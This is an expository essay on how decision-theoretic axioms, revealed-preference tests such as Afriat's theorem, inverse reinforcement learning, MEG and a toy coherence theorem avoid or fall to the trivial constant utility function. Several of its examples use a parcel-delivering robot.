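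In a later paper, *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond describes three axioms for the case in which all the probabilities are known:

- The agent's behaviour is defined for almost any finite decision tree.
- The agent behaves the same way at a choice whether the tree starts there or the choice is part of a larger tree.
- The lotteries that can result from the agent's behaviour depend only on which lotteries the tree makes available.

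These axioms imply that the agent has complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence. If its behaviour also changes continuously as the probabilities change, it maximises expected utility. The three axioms allow strict preferences, but they also allow total indifference, because an agent that considers every move acceptable satisfies all of them.

The first axiom includes the word "almost" because Hammond excluded trees in which chance takes a branch with probability 0. Suppose a parcel goes to the mail room with probability 1, and with probability 0 the robot gets to choose between the desk and losing the parcel. Whatever the robot would choose, the whole tree yields the mail room for certain. If moves that lead to the same lottery must be equally acceptable, the robot has to find both choices acceptable. By the second axiom, it must also find both acceptable when this choice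 is the entire tree, so it is indifferent between the desk and losing the parcel. The same argument works for any two lotteries, so if such trees were allowed, only an agent indifferent among all lotteries could satisfy the axioms.

This argument needs the assumption that moves leading to the same lottery are equally acceptable. The third axiom listed above is weaker, because it restricts which lotteries can result from the agent's behaviour, not which moves it may make. It would allow a robot that always insists on the desk, even on a branch with probability 0. In the later paper, Hammond says more cautiously that with zero probabilities the usual decision criteria allow sets of behaviour that are "too large".

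If only a totally indifferent agent could satisfy a set of axioms, the axioms would be useless as requirements of rationality for anyone who cares about anything. Adding a nontriviality axiom would make the set contradictory, so the other axioms have to change. One option is to exclude zero-probability branches, which Hammond considers reasonable for a single agent. But this causes trouble in game theory, because checking whether strategies are in equilibrium requires asking how the players would react if one of them deviated, and in equilibrium a deviation has probability 0.

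Hammond solves this by replacing zero probability with an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. Suppose the robot reaches its choice with an infinitesimal probability ε, and the desk, the mail room and a missing parcel have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. Planning to choose the desk gives an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.4ε, and planning to lose the parcel gives 0.6 − 0.6ε. The desk plan is better by ε, so the robot can prefer it even though it will almost certainly never face the choice. In effect, the robot compares ordinary expected utilities first and uses the infinitesimal parts to break ties.

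Zero-probability events also allow an agent to choose a dominated option while maximising expected utility. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, so it hits any particular point with probability 0. One act pays $1 wherever the dart lands, and another pays $1 unless the dart hits one chosen point. The second is never better and could be worse, but both have the same expected utility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that standard axiomatisations of expected utility violate dominance in cases like this. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* reports the related result that Savage's full set of seven axioms is incompatible with a strict dominance principle when there are countably infinitely many states. P5 doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can have it even if it cares a great deal about money.

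### The Zen monk

An observer can't infer a totally indifferent agent's beliefs from its preferences, but the agent could still have beliefs. In a 2007 objection based on this, the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk looking out over a valley. He believes that Mount Everest is on the other side and that K2 isn't, but he is "indifferent among all things". If such a monk is conceptually possible, they argue, "any account that conceptually ties degrees of belief to preferences is refuted".

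They argue against the idea that preferences are part of what a degree of belief is. According to Bruno de Finetti's betting interpretation, for example, your degree of belief in rain is given by the price at which you would buy or sell a bet on it. The monk is confident about Everest but wouldn't prefer winning a bet on it to losing one.

Elliott imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different beliefs but no desires. They have the same preferences, so their preferences can't determine their beliefs. People often object that nobody could have no desires, since even a monk would prefer an end to suffering to a kick in the shins. Elliott is inclined to think such a monk is possible, but argues that ruling him out wouldn't help, because people who do have desires can also share all their preferences and differ in their beliefs. In the example with two states and lunch as the prize, you would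 rank the four acts the same way whether you thought the probability of rain was 0.6 or 0.9.

Elliott therefore accepts that an agent's preferences at a given time don't always determine its beliefs. He doubts that the best-known defenders of the preference-based approach ever thought otherwise. Ramsey called the degree of a belief a "causal property" of it, which suggests that beliefs help to produce preferences and so are separate from them. Ramsey and Savage also intended their theorems only for idealised agents that satisfy all the axioms, including nontriviality, and didn't explain how to measure anyone else's beliefs.

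The philosopher David Lewis suggested that the right interpretation of an agent should also fit how its preferences would change if it learned something new. If several interpretations fit equally well, the best one attributes beliefs and desires that are reasonable given the agent's life and evidence. But nothing Zee and Zed could learn would give them preferences, because they don't want anything. Elliott adds that they could have slightly different beliefs even if they had much the same lives and the same evidence.

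### Elliott's defence

Elliott's own solution is to ask what Zee and Zed would prefer if they kept their beliefs but acquired desires. Suppose Zee thinks rain has a probability of 0.1 and Zed thinks it has a probability of 0.9. If both value lunch at 1, an apple at 0.1 and nothing at 0, then Zee is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives lunch if it rains and nothing otherwise, while Zed strictly prefers the gamble.

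Elliott develops the idea with a transparent robot called Robo. Robo has one compartment for beliefs and one for desires, and its designers built it to follow a decision theory close to expected utility theory. Investigators can see the state of each compartment and work out what Robo would prefer in any combination of states. They hold the belief compartment fixed and go through all possible states of the desire compartment, which gives them a set of possible preferences. They then look for the beliefs that would produce exactly that set. If different beliefs always produce different sets, only one state of belief fits, even if Robo currently has no desires.

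Unlike Robo's, human brains don't follow any decision theory exactly, and some malfunction, so Elliott would look at what a state does in typical, well-functioning members of the species. Beliefs also do more than shape preferences. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of an athlete who performs badly because he has little confidence that he will succeed.

Elliott accepts that such effects can be part of what makes a state a belief, but he gives the link to preferences more weight. If a child has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but behaves as if there were one, we conclude that the child believes in the werewolf. Elliott also argues that the link to preferences best explains why it makes sense to measure degrees of belief with numbers.

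This mostly works as a reply to Eriksson and Hájek. It ties belief to preference and still allows the monk to exist, a combination they claimed was impossible. But it assumes that for any two different sets of beliefs, there are some desires that would lead to different preferences when the same desires are paired with each set. Elliott finds this plausible but notes that a proof would depend on the exact decision theory.

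The assumption fails if desires can depend on the state in the way Baccelli describes. Suppose Zed comes to value lunch at 1 whatever the weather. His bet on rain is worth 0.9 to him, and his bet on no rain is worth 0.1. Zee would have the same preferences if she valued lunch at 9 when it rains and at 1/9 when it doesn't, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. Whatever Zed desires, Zee could have desires that give her the same preferences, so both monks have the same set of possible preferences. To rule this out, Elliott needs to assume that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state, or to rely on other features of beliefs, such as how they respond to evidence.

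His defence also doesn't help anyone who has only an agent's choices to go on. Elliott says his question is what degrees of belief are, not how to find them by observing choices. Robo's investigators can see inside it and know what it would do if its desires changed. Someone who could only watch Zee and Zed choose between bets on the weather couldn't tell which of them expected rain.

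## How do methods that infer goals from behaviour avoid the constant answer?

Economists and AI researchers often try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. A constant utility function fits any behaviour, so each of their methods needs a way to exclude it. Economists who test consumer choice assume that the agent could always be slightly better off. Machine learning researchers either look for a goal under which the observed behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives, or assume that an agent with no preferences would choose at random.

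### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a test of whether a finite list of purchases is consistent with utility maximisation. Each entry in the list gives the prices of some goods and the bundle (a quantity of each good) that the agent bought. A purchase directly reveals a preference for bundle A over bundle B if the agent bought A when B cost no more. Purchases can also reveal a preference through a chain. For example, if they reveal a preference for A over B and for B over C, they also reveal a preference for A over C.

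The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if an agent's purchases reveal a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain of preferences, the agent never bought B when A was strictly cheaper.

Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and you buy one apple and two oranges. The next day apples cost $2 and oranges cost $1, and you buy two apples and one orange.

| Prices | Bundle A: 1 apple, 2 oranges | Bundle B: 2 apples, 1 orange |
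|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, oranges $2 | $5 (you buy this) | $4 |
| Apples $2, oranges $1 | $4 | $5 (you buy this) |

On the first day you bought A when B was cheaper, which reveals a preference for A over B. On the second day you bought B when A was cheaper, so you violated GARP. But if you value all bundles equally, both purchases were optimal.

Requiring a non-constant utility function doesn't help. A function that assigns 1 to A, 1 to B and 0 to every other bundle isn't constant, yet it makes both purchases optimal. Assigning 1 to everything the agent bought gives a similar function for any list of purchases, so the test needs a stronger assumption than Savage's nontriviality axiom.

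That assumption is local nonsatiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle, there is another that the agent strictly prefers. On the first day, B would have left you with $1 to spare, so you could also have afforded any bundle close enough to B. By local nonsatiation, you strictly prefer one of these to B. If you like apples, it might be two and a half apples and one orange, which cost $4.50. You bought A instead, so you rank A at least as high as this better bundle, and therefore strictly above B. By the same reasoning, your second purchase shows that you rank B strictly above A, which is a contradiction.

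According to Afriat's theorem, as stated in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, monotone and concave utility function rationalises them. Monotone means more is better, and concave means roughly that extra units matter less the more you have. If any locally nonsatiated function rationalises the purchases, one with these three properties does too, so a finite list of purchases can never show that an agent is locally nonsatiated but not monotone.

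In a February 2026 draft, Andrews misstated local nonsatiation as the condition that "more is at least weakly preferred to less". A constant function satisfies that condition, so every list of purchases would pass. The August version requires a nearby bundle that the agent strictly prefers.

The theorem also gives a way to find the utility function. You look for a utility u for each purchased bundle and a positive number λ for each purchase, which acts as the value of an extra dollar at the time. For each purchase and each other bundle on the list, the numbers must satisfy

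u(other bundle) − u(purchased bundle) ≤ λ × (cost of other bundle − cost of purchased bundle)

with both costs at the prices of that purchase. In the fruit example, this gives u(B) − u(A) ≤ −λ₁ and u(A) − u(B) ≤ −λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive. If they could be 0, you could solve the inequalities by setting u(A) = u(B). This is the constant answer again, and it describes someone for whom an extra dollar is worth nothing.

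Suppose instead that you had bought three apples and one orange on the first day, and one apple and three oranges on the second. Each bundle would have cost $5 on the day you bought it, when the other would have cost $7. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, since 0 ≤ 7 − 5. One utility function that fits is the smaller of (apples + 2 × oranges − 5) and (2 × apples + oranges − 5). It assigns 0 to both bundles and at most 0 to anything else you could have afforded on either day.

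### The efficiency index

GARP either holds or fails, but Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly it fails, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). To compute it, you multiply the amount the agent spent on each purchase by the same number e between 0 and 1, then compare the result with the cost of other bundles. The index is the largest e for which the purchases pass GARP (strictly, the least upper bound of such values).

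In the fruit example, if e is 0.9, each $5 purchase counts as $4.50. The other bundle, at $4, is still strictly cheaper, so the purchases fail. If e is 0.8, each purchase counts as $4, and the other bundle is no longer strictly cheaper. The index is therefore 0.8.

*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) interprets the index as a measure of wasted money. On this view, an agent with a low index spends more than necessary to reach its utility targets. For example, if you value A and B equally, you could have reached the same utility on either day for $4, which is 80% of what you spent.

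Requiring the agent to avoid waste also excludes the constant function. If every bundle has the same utility, the cheapest way to reach that utility is to buy nothing. An agent that spends $5 therefore wastes all of it, even though it still maximises its utility.

The CCEI can miss a violation if two bundles cost exactly the same. Suppose both fruits cost $1 on the first day and you buy A, when B costs the same $3. On the second day apples cost $2 and oranges cost $1, and you buy B for $5 when A costs $4. This violates GARP, but the index is 1. For any e below 1, your first purchase no longer reveals a preference for A over B, so the violation disappears. Andrews proves that if the tester draws prices at random from continuous distributions and the agent always spends its whole budget, such ties have probability 0. (He also assumes that each choice depends only on the current prices and budget.)

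### Testing language models for coherence

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using theorems like Afriat's to evaluate and train language models. A tester would invent choice problems, collect the model's answers and compute a penalty for any inconsistency. Nobody has to label the right answers. Developers could report the penalty as a score or add it to the quantity that training minimises.

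He describes three penalties, the first for inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to rain and 0.4 to no rain. Someone could sell it two tickets: for 35 cents, one that pays 50 cents if it rains, and for 20 cents, one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. Both prices are fair by the model's own probabilities. The model pays 55 cents and gets back 50 whatever the weather. It loses 5 cents on total stakes of a dollar, so the penalty is 0.05. De Finetti proved that the largest such guaranteed loss is zero if and only if the model's answers fit some assignment of probabilities.

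This penalty is 0.05 whatever the model values, even if it doesn't care about money. Andrews asks the model for its probabilities, whereas Savage infers beliefs from preferences. Andrews then uses imaginary bets to measure how inconsistent the probabilities are.

The second penalty is 1 minus the CCEI. The tester gives the model prices and a budget and asks what it would buy. For the fruit purchases, the penalty would be 0.2.

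The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together, using a theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The model divides a budget between claims that pay $1 if it rains and claims that pay $1 if it doesn't. Its purchases pass if they all maximise expected utility under one set of probabilities and one concave, strictly increasing utility function for money. If rain claims become more expensive relative to the others, a model that passes never buys more rain claims and fewer of the others.

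Suppose the model did this with the numbers from the fruit example. When rain claims cost $1 and the others cost $2, it holds one rain claim and two of the others. When the prices are swapped, it holds two rain claims and one of the others. To measure the violation's severity, Andrews counts one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger when multiplied by a number e. The model's payoffs are all $1 or $2, so the violation remains for any e above 0.5 and disappears at 0.5. The penalty is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

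The second and third penalties assume that more is better. If a model doesn't care how much fruit or money it gets, it may choose inconsistently, and the penalties will count its indifference as irrationality. Training it to reduce the penalties would push it to act as though it wanted more of whatever the tester offers.

Andrews points out that a model with no penalty could still have any goal. It may act on consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function, but "both could be terrible". He therefore wants to use the penalties alongside other ways of evaluating and training models.

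A model can also pass without doing anything that resembles pursuing a goal. Suppose a program always spends half its budget on apples and half on oranges. With $5 a day, it buys 2.5 apples and 1.25 oranges on the first day, then 1.25 apples and 2.5 oranges on the second, when the prices are swapped. Each bundle would have cost $6.25 on the other day, so the program passes. It passes at any prices, because spending half on each good maximises the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges. But the program just halves its budget and divides by each price, without computing that product or comparing bundles.

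### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and an algorithm looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Zero reward in every state is always one of them, because every policy then collects the same total.

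Suppose the parcel robot takes the stairs every day. As before, the stairs lead to the desk with probability 0.7 and a missing parcel with probability 0.3, while the lift leads to the mail room. If R gives the reward for each outcome, the stairs are optimal when

0.7 × R(desk) + 0.3 × R(missing) − R(mail room) ≥ 0

Three zeros satisfy this, as does any other constant.

Ng and Russell's solution was to look for rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. In this example, the left-hand side is the margin by which the stairs beat the lift. With many states, the method adds up the margins over the second-best action in each state, as Cevher explains in the lecture slides *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*.

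Doubling all the rewards doubles the margin, so there is no largest margin unless the rewards have a limit (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the largest margin for the robot is 2, with a reward of 1 for the desk, 1 for a missing parcel and −1 for the mail room. These rewards aren't constant, but they aren't very plausible either, because they describe a robot that wants to keep the parcel out of the mail room and doesn't mind losing it.

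The method also includes a simplicity term, which multiplies the sum of the rewards' absolute values by a weight and subtracts the result from the margin. If the weight is 0.5, a unit of reward is worth including only if it adds at least 0.5 to the margin. A unit of reward for a missing parcel adds only 0.3, so that reward becomes 0. The rewards for the desk and the mail room stay at 1 and −1, which is a more sensible description of a delivery robot's goal.

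A heavier weight on the simplicity term sets more of the rewards to 0. At 0.8 only the mail room's −1 remains, and above 1 all three rewards are 0. The simplest reward function is the constant one, so the simplicity term can produce the answer that the margin term was meant to exclude.

Maximising the margin also doesn't test whether the robot has a goal at all. The robot could be indifferent to where parcels go and take the stairs only because its program contains the instruction "take the stairs". The method would still return the same non-constant rewards.

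### Noisy choice

Researchers have since mostly replaced the margin approach with a model of noisy choice, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In this model, an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If there are two options, A and B,

probability of A = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B)))

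If A and B have the same utility, the probability of choosing A is 1/2. A constant utility function therefore predicts that the agent will choose each option about half the time. Suppose the agent chooses A 80 times out of 100. A fair coin would land heads at least 80 times in fewer than one in a billion sets of 100 tosses, so constant utility is a very poor fit. The best-fitting utilities predict A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Their ratio is 4, so exp(U(A) − U(B)) = 4, and the utility gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

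The size of the gap we infer depends on how noisy we assume the agent is. Many versions multiply all utilities by a rationality parameter β, which is 0 for an agent that chooses at random and grows as the agent makes fewer mistakes. From the 80 choices, we can then infer only that β multiplied by the gap is ln 4, so we can't distinguish a strong preference from a weaker one that the agent acts on more carefully.

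Unlike the margin method, the noisy-choice model lets us infer that an agent has no preference. If the agent chooses A 50 times out of 100, equal utilities fit best. But this inference assumes that indifferent agents choose at random. An indifferent agent might instead take A every time because A comes first on the list, and fitting the model would then wrongly indicate a strong preference for A.

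An observer can also learn more about an agent's rewards when its choices are noisy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) start from the known result that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward function. They study agents whose choices are noisy because they get a bonus for keeping them random. If such an agent acts on the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover the rewards. Observing the agent under two different discount factors (which set how much less it values later rewards) can also be enough.

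The parcel robot shows why a second environment helps. If it takes the stairs 80% of the time, we learn only that the stairs are worth ln 4 more than the lift, and many combinations of the three utilities would explain that. Suppose we then change the stairs to succeed half the time, and we see the robot take them half the time. The stairs and the lift are now equally good, so the mail room's utility must be halfway between those of the desk and a missing parcel, which is 0.5 if the desk is 1 and a missing parcel is 0. On this scale, the original stairs were worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 more than the lift, so β is ln 4 divided by 0.2, or about 6.9.

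All of this assumes that the agent's mistakes are random. People also make systematic mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeating the same mistake leads the method to infer the wrong preferences. If someone means to get up early but oversleeps 80 days out of 100, the method infers that they prefer to oversleep.

### Why simplicity isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what we could infer about a person if we didn't assume how rational they are. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's policy perfectly has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

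Any reward function will do, since there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces the observed policy. An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and a reward function, and they find three degenerate explanations that are close to the shortest possible. For a robot that always takes the stairs, they would be:

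- The robot's reward is zero everywhere, and its planner produces "take the stairs" whatever the reward is.
- The robot gets a reward of 1 for whatever its policy does, here taking the stairs, and its planner maximises immediate reward.
- The robot gets a reward of −1 for taking the stairs, and its planner minimises immediate reward.

All three explanations are short because each needs only the policy and a few simple operations. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. An explanation that people would find reasonable probably has to be longer, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

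A nontriviality condition on rewards excludes only the first explanation. Assuming that the planner is at least roughly rational excludes the first and the third, but not the second, in which the robot is perfectly rational and has a non-constant reward function. Excluding the second requires restricting what the reward can depend on, for example by allowing the parcel's final location but not the robot's own actions.

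We also can't use simplicity to determine whether an agent is succeeding or failing. If a planner and a reward function explain a policy, reversing both gives another explanation of the same policy that is only slightly longer. For example, a robot that tries to deliver parcels and does it fairly well behaves exactly like one that tries to lose them and does it badly in just the right way.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge some gaps in the argument. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Their claim that reasonable explanations are complex is a conjecture, supported by the variety of human biases and by how much people disagree about what is rational. But the three degenerate explanations are simple in any ordinary language, so a general preference for simplicity is unlikely to exclude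 them.

They conclude that inferring what someone wants requires "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which observation can't supply. People presumably share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

### Measuring goal-directedness

The methods described so far infer which goal an agent has. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it has a given goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

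Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). You start with a utility function and, for each level of expected utility an agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these are noisy-choice policies with different values of β, including negative values for agents that do worse than chance. You then take the policy that best predicts the observed behaviour and compare its predictions with those of an agent that chooses at random.

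In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with a block of cheese on the left or the right. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility of getting the cheese is 1 and that of missing it is −1, and the best prediction comes from β = ln 2. Since the utilities differ by 2, β multiplied by the gap is again ln 4. The score is the average log probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction, minus the same average for random choice:

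(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. The score measures the evidence that the mouse is pursuing a goal rather than choosing at random. If 80 of the mouse's 100 moves are towards the cheese, the goal-directed policy makes that sequence about 230 million times as probable as random choice does.

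MEG doesn't need to exclude constant utility functions, because they always score zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent can't be goal-directed towards a utility function it can't affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it chooses uniformly at random and predicts the agent's behaviour no better than chance. The same proof works for a constant function. If you don't know which utility function to test, you take the highest score among the candidates. For the cheese, there are essentially three: wanting it, wanting to avoid it and not caring. Not caring scores zero, so including it can't raise the mouse's score.

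In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal square without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. The researchers brought the goal closer to constant by increasing the number of goal squares from one to four. The agent was optimal each time, but its MEG score for the goal it had been trained on fell, because more policies would have done well by accident. With a constant utility function, every policy does equally well, so success is no evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal.

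The score stayed high when the researchers searched a class of utility functions instead. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well. A high score therefore shows that some goal in the class predicts the behaviour, but that goal may not be the one the designer intended.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG counts both reliably bad and reliably good performance as evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such agents a negative score if this seems wrong. That would distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, but not from one that wants to avoid cheese and always fails.

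The score also depends on which variables the utility function can refer to. If utilities can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because the agent might want to do whatever it does. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's second degenerate explanation. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by assigning utilities only to other variables, such as the states the agent reaches. For the same reason, they don't think it would be informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

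Even this doesn't always separate goals from habits. Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It finds the cheese half the time, so its score for the cheese is 0. But its score for being on the left side of the grid is 0.69, the same as the cheese score of a mouse that always finds the cheese. To tell whether the mouse wants to be on the left or turns left out of habit, someone would have to change the situation, for example by starting it on the far left, where it would have to stay put or turn right to remain on that side.

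## What does the toy coherence theorem for policies prove?

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a post from August 2024, the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell ask which values would make an agent's whole policy optimal, including what it would do in situations it never meets. Some policies are optimal only if those values are constant.

### The setting

The agent acts in a deterministic Markov decision process, so the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. The agent makes a fixed number of moves, always knows which state it is in, and may act differently in the same state at different times. Value depends only on the final state.

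Suppose the parcel robot has finished its deliveries and is in one of three rooms, A, B or C. Once an hour until the building closes, it either stays where it is or moves to one of the other two rooms. Each room has a value, and the robot gets the value of the room it ends in.

A policy is optimal if, from every room at every hour, it leads to a final room at least as good as any other the robot could still reach. This is weak optimality, so if all three rooms have the same value, every policy is optimal.

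The example in the post is a policy of always staying put. A robot that starts in room A ends there, although it could have ended in B or C, so A must be worth at least as much as either. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three rooms must have the same value.

This argument uses all three starting points. An observer who watches the robot for a single day might see it stay in A, which fits a robot that likes A best. Any single run in any building fits some non-constant values, because the observer can always suppose that the robot wanted to end up where it did. To apply the theorem, the observer needs to know the policy, either by starting the robot in different rooms or by reading its program.

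The theorem also has to assume that nothing along the way has value. Otherwise the robot might stay put because it earns a point each time it does. Wentworth and Lorell note that with complete freedom to choose such rewards, you can find non-constant ones that make any given policy optimal. You can do this by making the reward for whatever the policy does at each step large enough to outweigh everything that comes later. But these rewards have to be for the robot's moves. Rewards for being in a particular room at a particular hour wouldn't explain why the robot stays put. If being in B at three o'clock earned more points than being in A, a robot in A at two o'clock should have moved to B, since it could still reach every room afterwards.

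### Working backwards

The general proof uses backward induction, which means starting with the values of the final states and working out, one move at a time, the best result the agent can still get:

V[s, t] = the highest V[s′, t + 1] among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one move

At the end, V is simply the value of the final state.

In a second building, the rooms are in a row, so the robot can move between A and B and between B and C, but not directly between A and C. A is worth 1, B 0.6 and C 0. With one move left, V is 1 for A and B, because the robot can end in A from either. V is 0.6 for C, because the best room the robot can reach from there is B. With two moves left, V is 1 for C as well, because the robot can go to B and then to A. A policy is optimal exactly when every move leads to a state with the highest V available.

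Wentworth's earlier post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* introduces this kind of consistency with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If the stored results are 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, you can find a mistake by checking each entry against the two before it, since 1 + 2 isn't 4. Similarly, each entry of V must equal the highest entry reachable in one move.

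In the theorem, we know the policy but not the values. Wentworth and Lorell look for what I'll call reversals, where the policy picks A over B in one state and B over A in another at the same time step, although both were available in both states. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires V[A] ≥ V[B] and the second requires V[B] ≥ V[A], so V[A] = V[B]. These are the values of the final states that the policy reaches from A and B, so a reversal partway through implies that those two final states are equally good.

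These may differ from the states in which the reversal occurred. Suppose the robot has two moves left in the building with rooms in a row. It stays where it is on the first move, and on the second it moves from A to B, moves from B to C, or stays in C. The first move contains a reversal between A and B, because the robot stays in each when it could have moved to the other. But a robot that stays in A ends in B, and a robot that stays in B ends in C, so the reversal implies that ending in B is as good as ending in C. Ending in A could still be worse, since the policy is optimal if A is worth 0 and the other two rooms are worth 1.

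Equalities can also form chains, and when the chains connect all the final states, only constant values are left. The theorem in the post also proves the converse, that if a policy is optimal only for constant values, its inconsistent revealed preferences connect all the final states, directly or through a chain.

### An exact version

For "exactly" to hold, inconsistency must include more than reversals. In a third building, one-way doors lead only from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. With one move left, the robot can go through the door or stay where it is, and it always stays. It therefore picks A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {C, A}. It never faces the same pair twice, so there is no reversal. But for these choices to be optimal, A must be at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and C at least as good as A, so once again all three have the same value.

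Wentworth and Lorell define inconsistency using reversals, but near the end of their proof they also treat a cycle of this kind as an inconsistency. The theorem is false unless such cycles count as inconsistencies.

The following version, which isn't in the post, uses the same reasoning and includes cycles from the start. From each state at each time before the end, the policy leads to some final state X. Each other next step the agent could have taken there gives an arrow from X to Y, the final state it would have reached by taking that step and following its policy from then on. The arrow means that X has to be at least as good as Y.

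If the agent can end in at least two different states, a policy is optimal only for constant values exactly when the arrows lead from every final state to every other, either directly or through other final states. (States that the agent can't end in don't count, because they could have any value.)

To prove this, we first show that a policy is optimal for some values exactly when no arrow points from a worse final state to a better one. An optimal policy never passes up a better final state, so it produces no such arrow. Conversely, suppose there is no such arrow. The arrows for the last move compare the agent's choice with every alternative, so its last move is optimal from every state. Now consider the move before that. Since the last move is always optimal, following the policy after any next step gives the best result available from there. The arrows compare the result of the agent's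 choice with the results of all the alternatives, so this move is optimal too. The same argument works for each earlier move.

If you can follow the arrows from every final state to every other, then for any two final states X and Y, X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as X, so all final states have the same value. Otherwise, there are two final states X and Y with no route from X to Y. If X and everything reachable from it have value 0, and the rest, including Y, have value 1, then no arrow leads from a 0 to a 1. The policy is therefore optimal for these values, which aren't constant.

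With the one-way doors, the arrows go from A to B to C and back to A. In the example with the rooms in a row, no arrow starts at A, so A could be worse than the others.

### How many policies the theorem excludes

The post shows that some policies fit only constant values but doesn't give their number. In the first building, where the robot can go from any room to any other, a rule for the last move gives a destination for each of the three rooms, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. If the robot ends in each room from some starting point, arrows lead from every room to both of the others, and only constant values fit. Three starting points can cover three rooms only if each leads to a different room, so the last move has to be a permutation. Six of the 27 rules are permutations: staying put, three swaps of two rooms, and two cycles through all three.

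Under the other 21 rules, there is at least one room the robot never ends in. Every policy that uses one of these rules fits values on which one such room is worse than the others and the others are equally good. With these values, any pattern of earlier moves is optimal too, because the robot will end in a good room wherever it is before its last move.

With n rooms, the share of policies that fit only constant values is n! / nⁿ, which quickly becomes tiny:

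| Rooms | Rules for the last move | Rules that fit only constant values | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 | 0.036% |

The same trick made any list of purchases look optimal, because there are always bundles the consumer didn't buy. Here it fails only if every final state is one the agent reaches from some earlier state.

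Restricting the robot's movements can increase the share of policies that only constant values fit. Suppose the east and west wings have two rooms each, and the robot has two moves. It can go anywhere on the first, but then the door between the wings locks. If its last move is a permutation within each wing, the two east rooms must be equally good, and so must the two west rooms. The east rooms could still be better than the west rooms if the robot's first move always takes it east, but all four must be equally good if it goes east from some rooms and west from others. For 896 of the 4,096 policies, or about 22%, only constant values fit, compared with 9.4% if the door never locks.

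The theorem excludes far more policies when many situations lead to the same few outcomes. Suppose a building has ten entrances and two prize rooms, and the robot can reach either room from any entrance. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and non-constant values fit only two of them, always going to the first room and always going to the second. With three prize rooms, non-constant values fit about 5% of policies. Passing the test is therefore informative if the agent repeatedly faces the same few outcomes, but not if there are about as many outcomes as situations.

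### Whether the agent makes a mistake

People often object to money-pump arguments that nobody will try to exploit the agent, or that the agent would notice and change its behaviour. Wentworth and Lorell consider it an advantage that their theorem involves no trades and no exploiter. The robot's choices come from the building itself. If the rooms in the first building are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and the robot is equally likely to start in each, it gets about 0.53 on average by staying put and would get 1 by always going to A. Staying put also does worse than the best policy for any other room values that aren't all equal.

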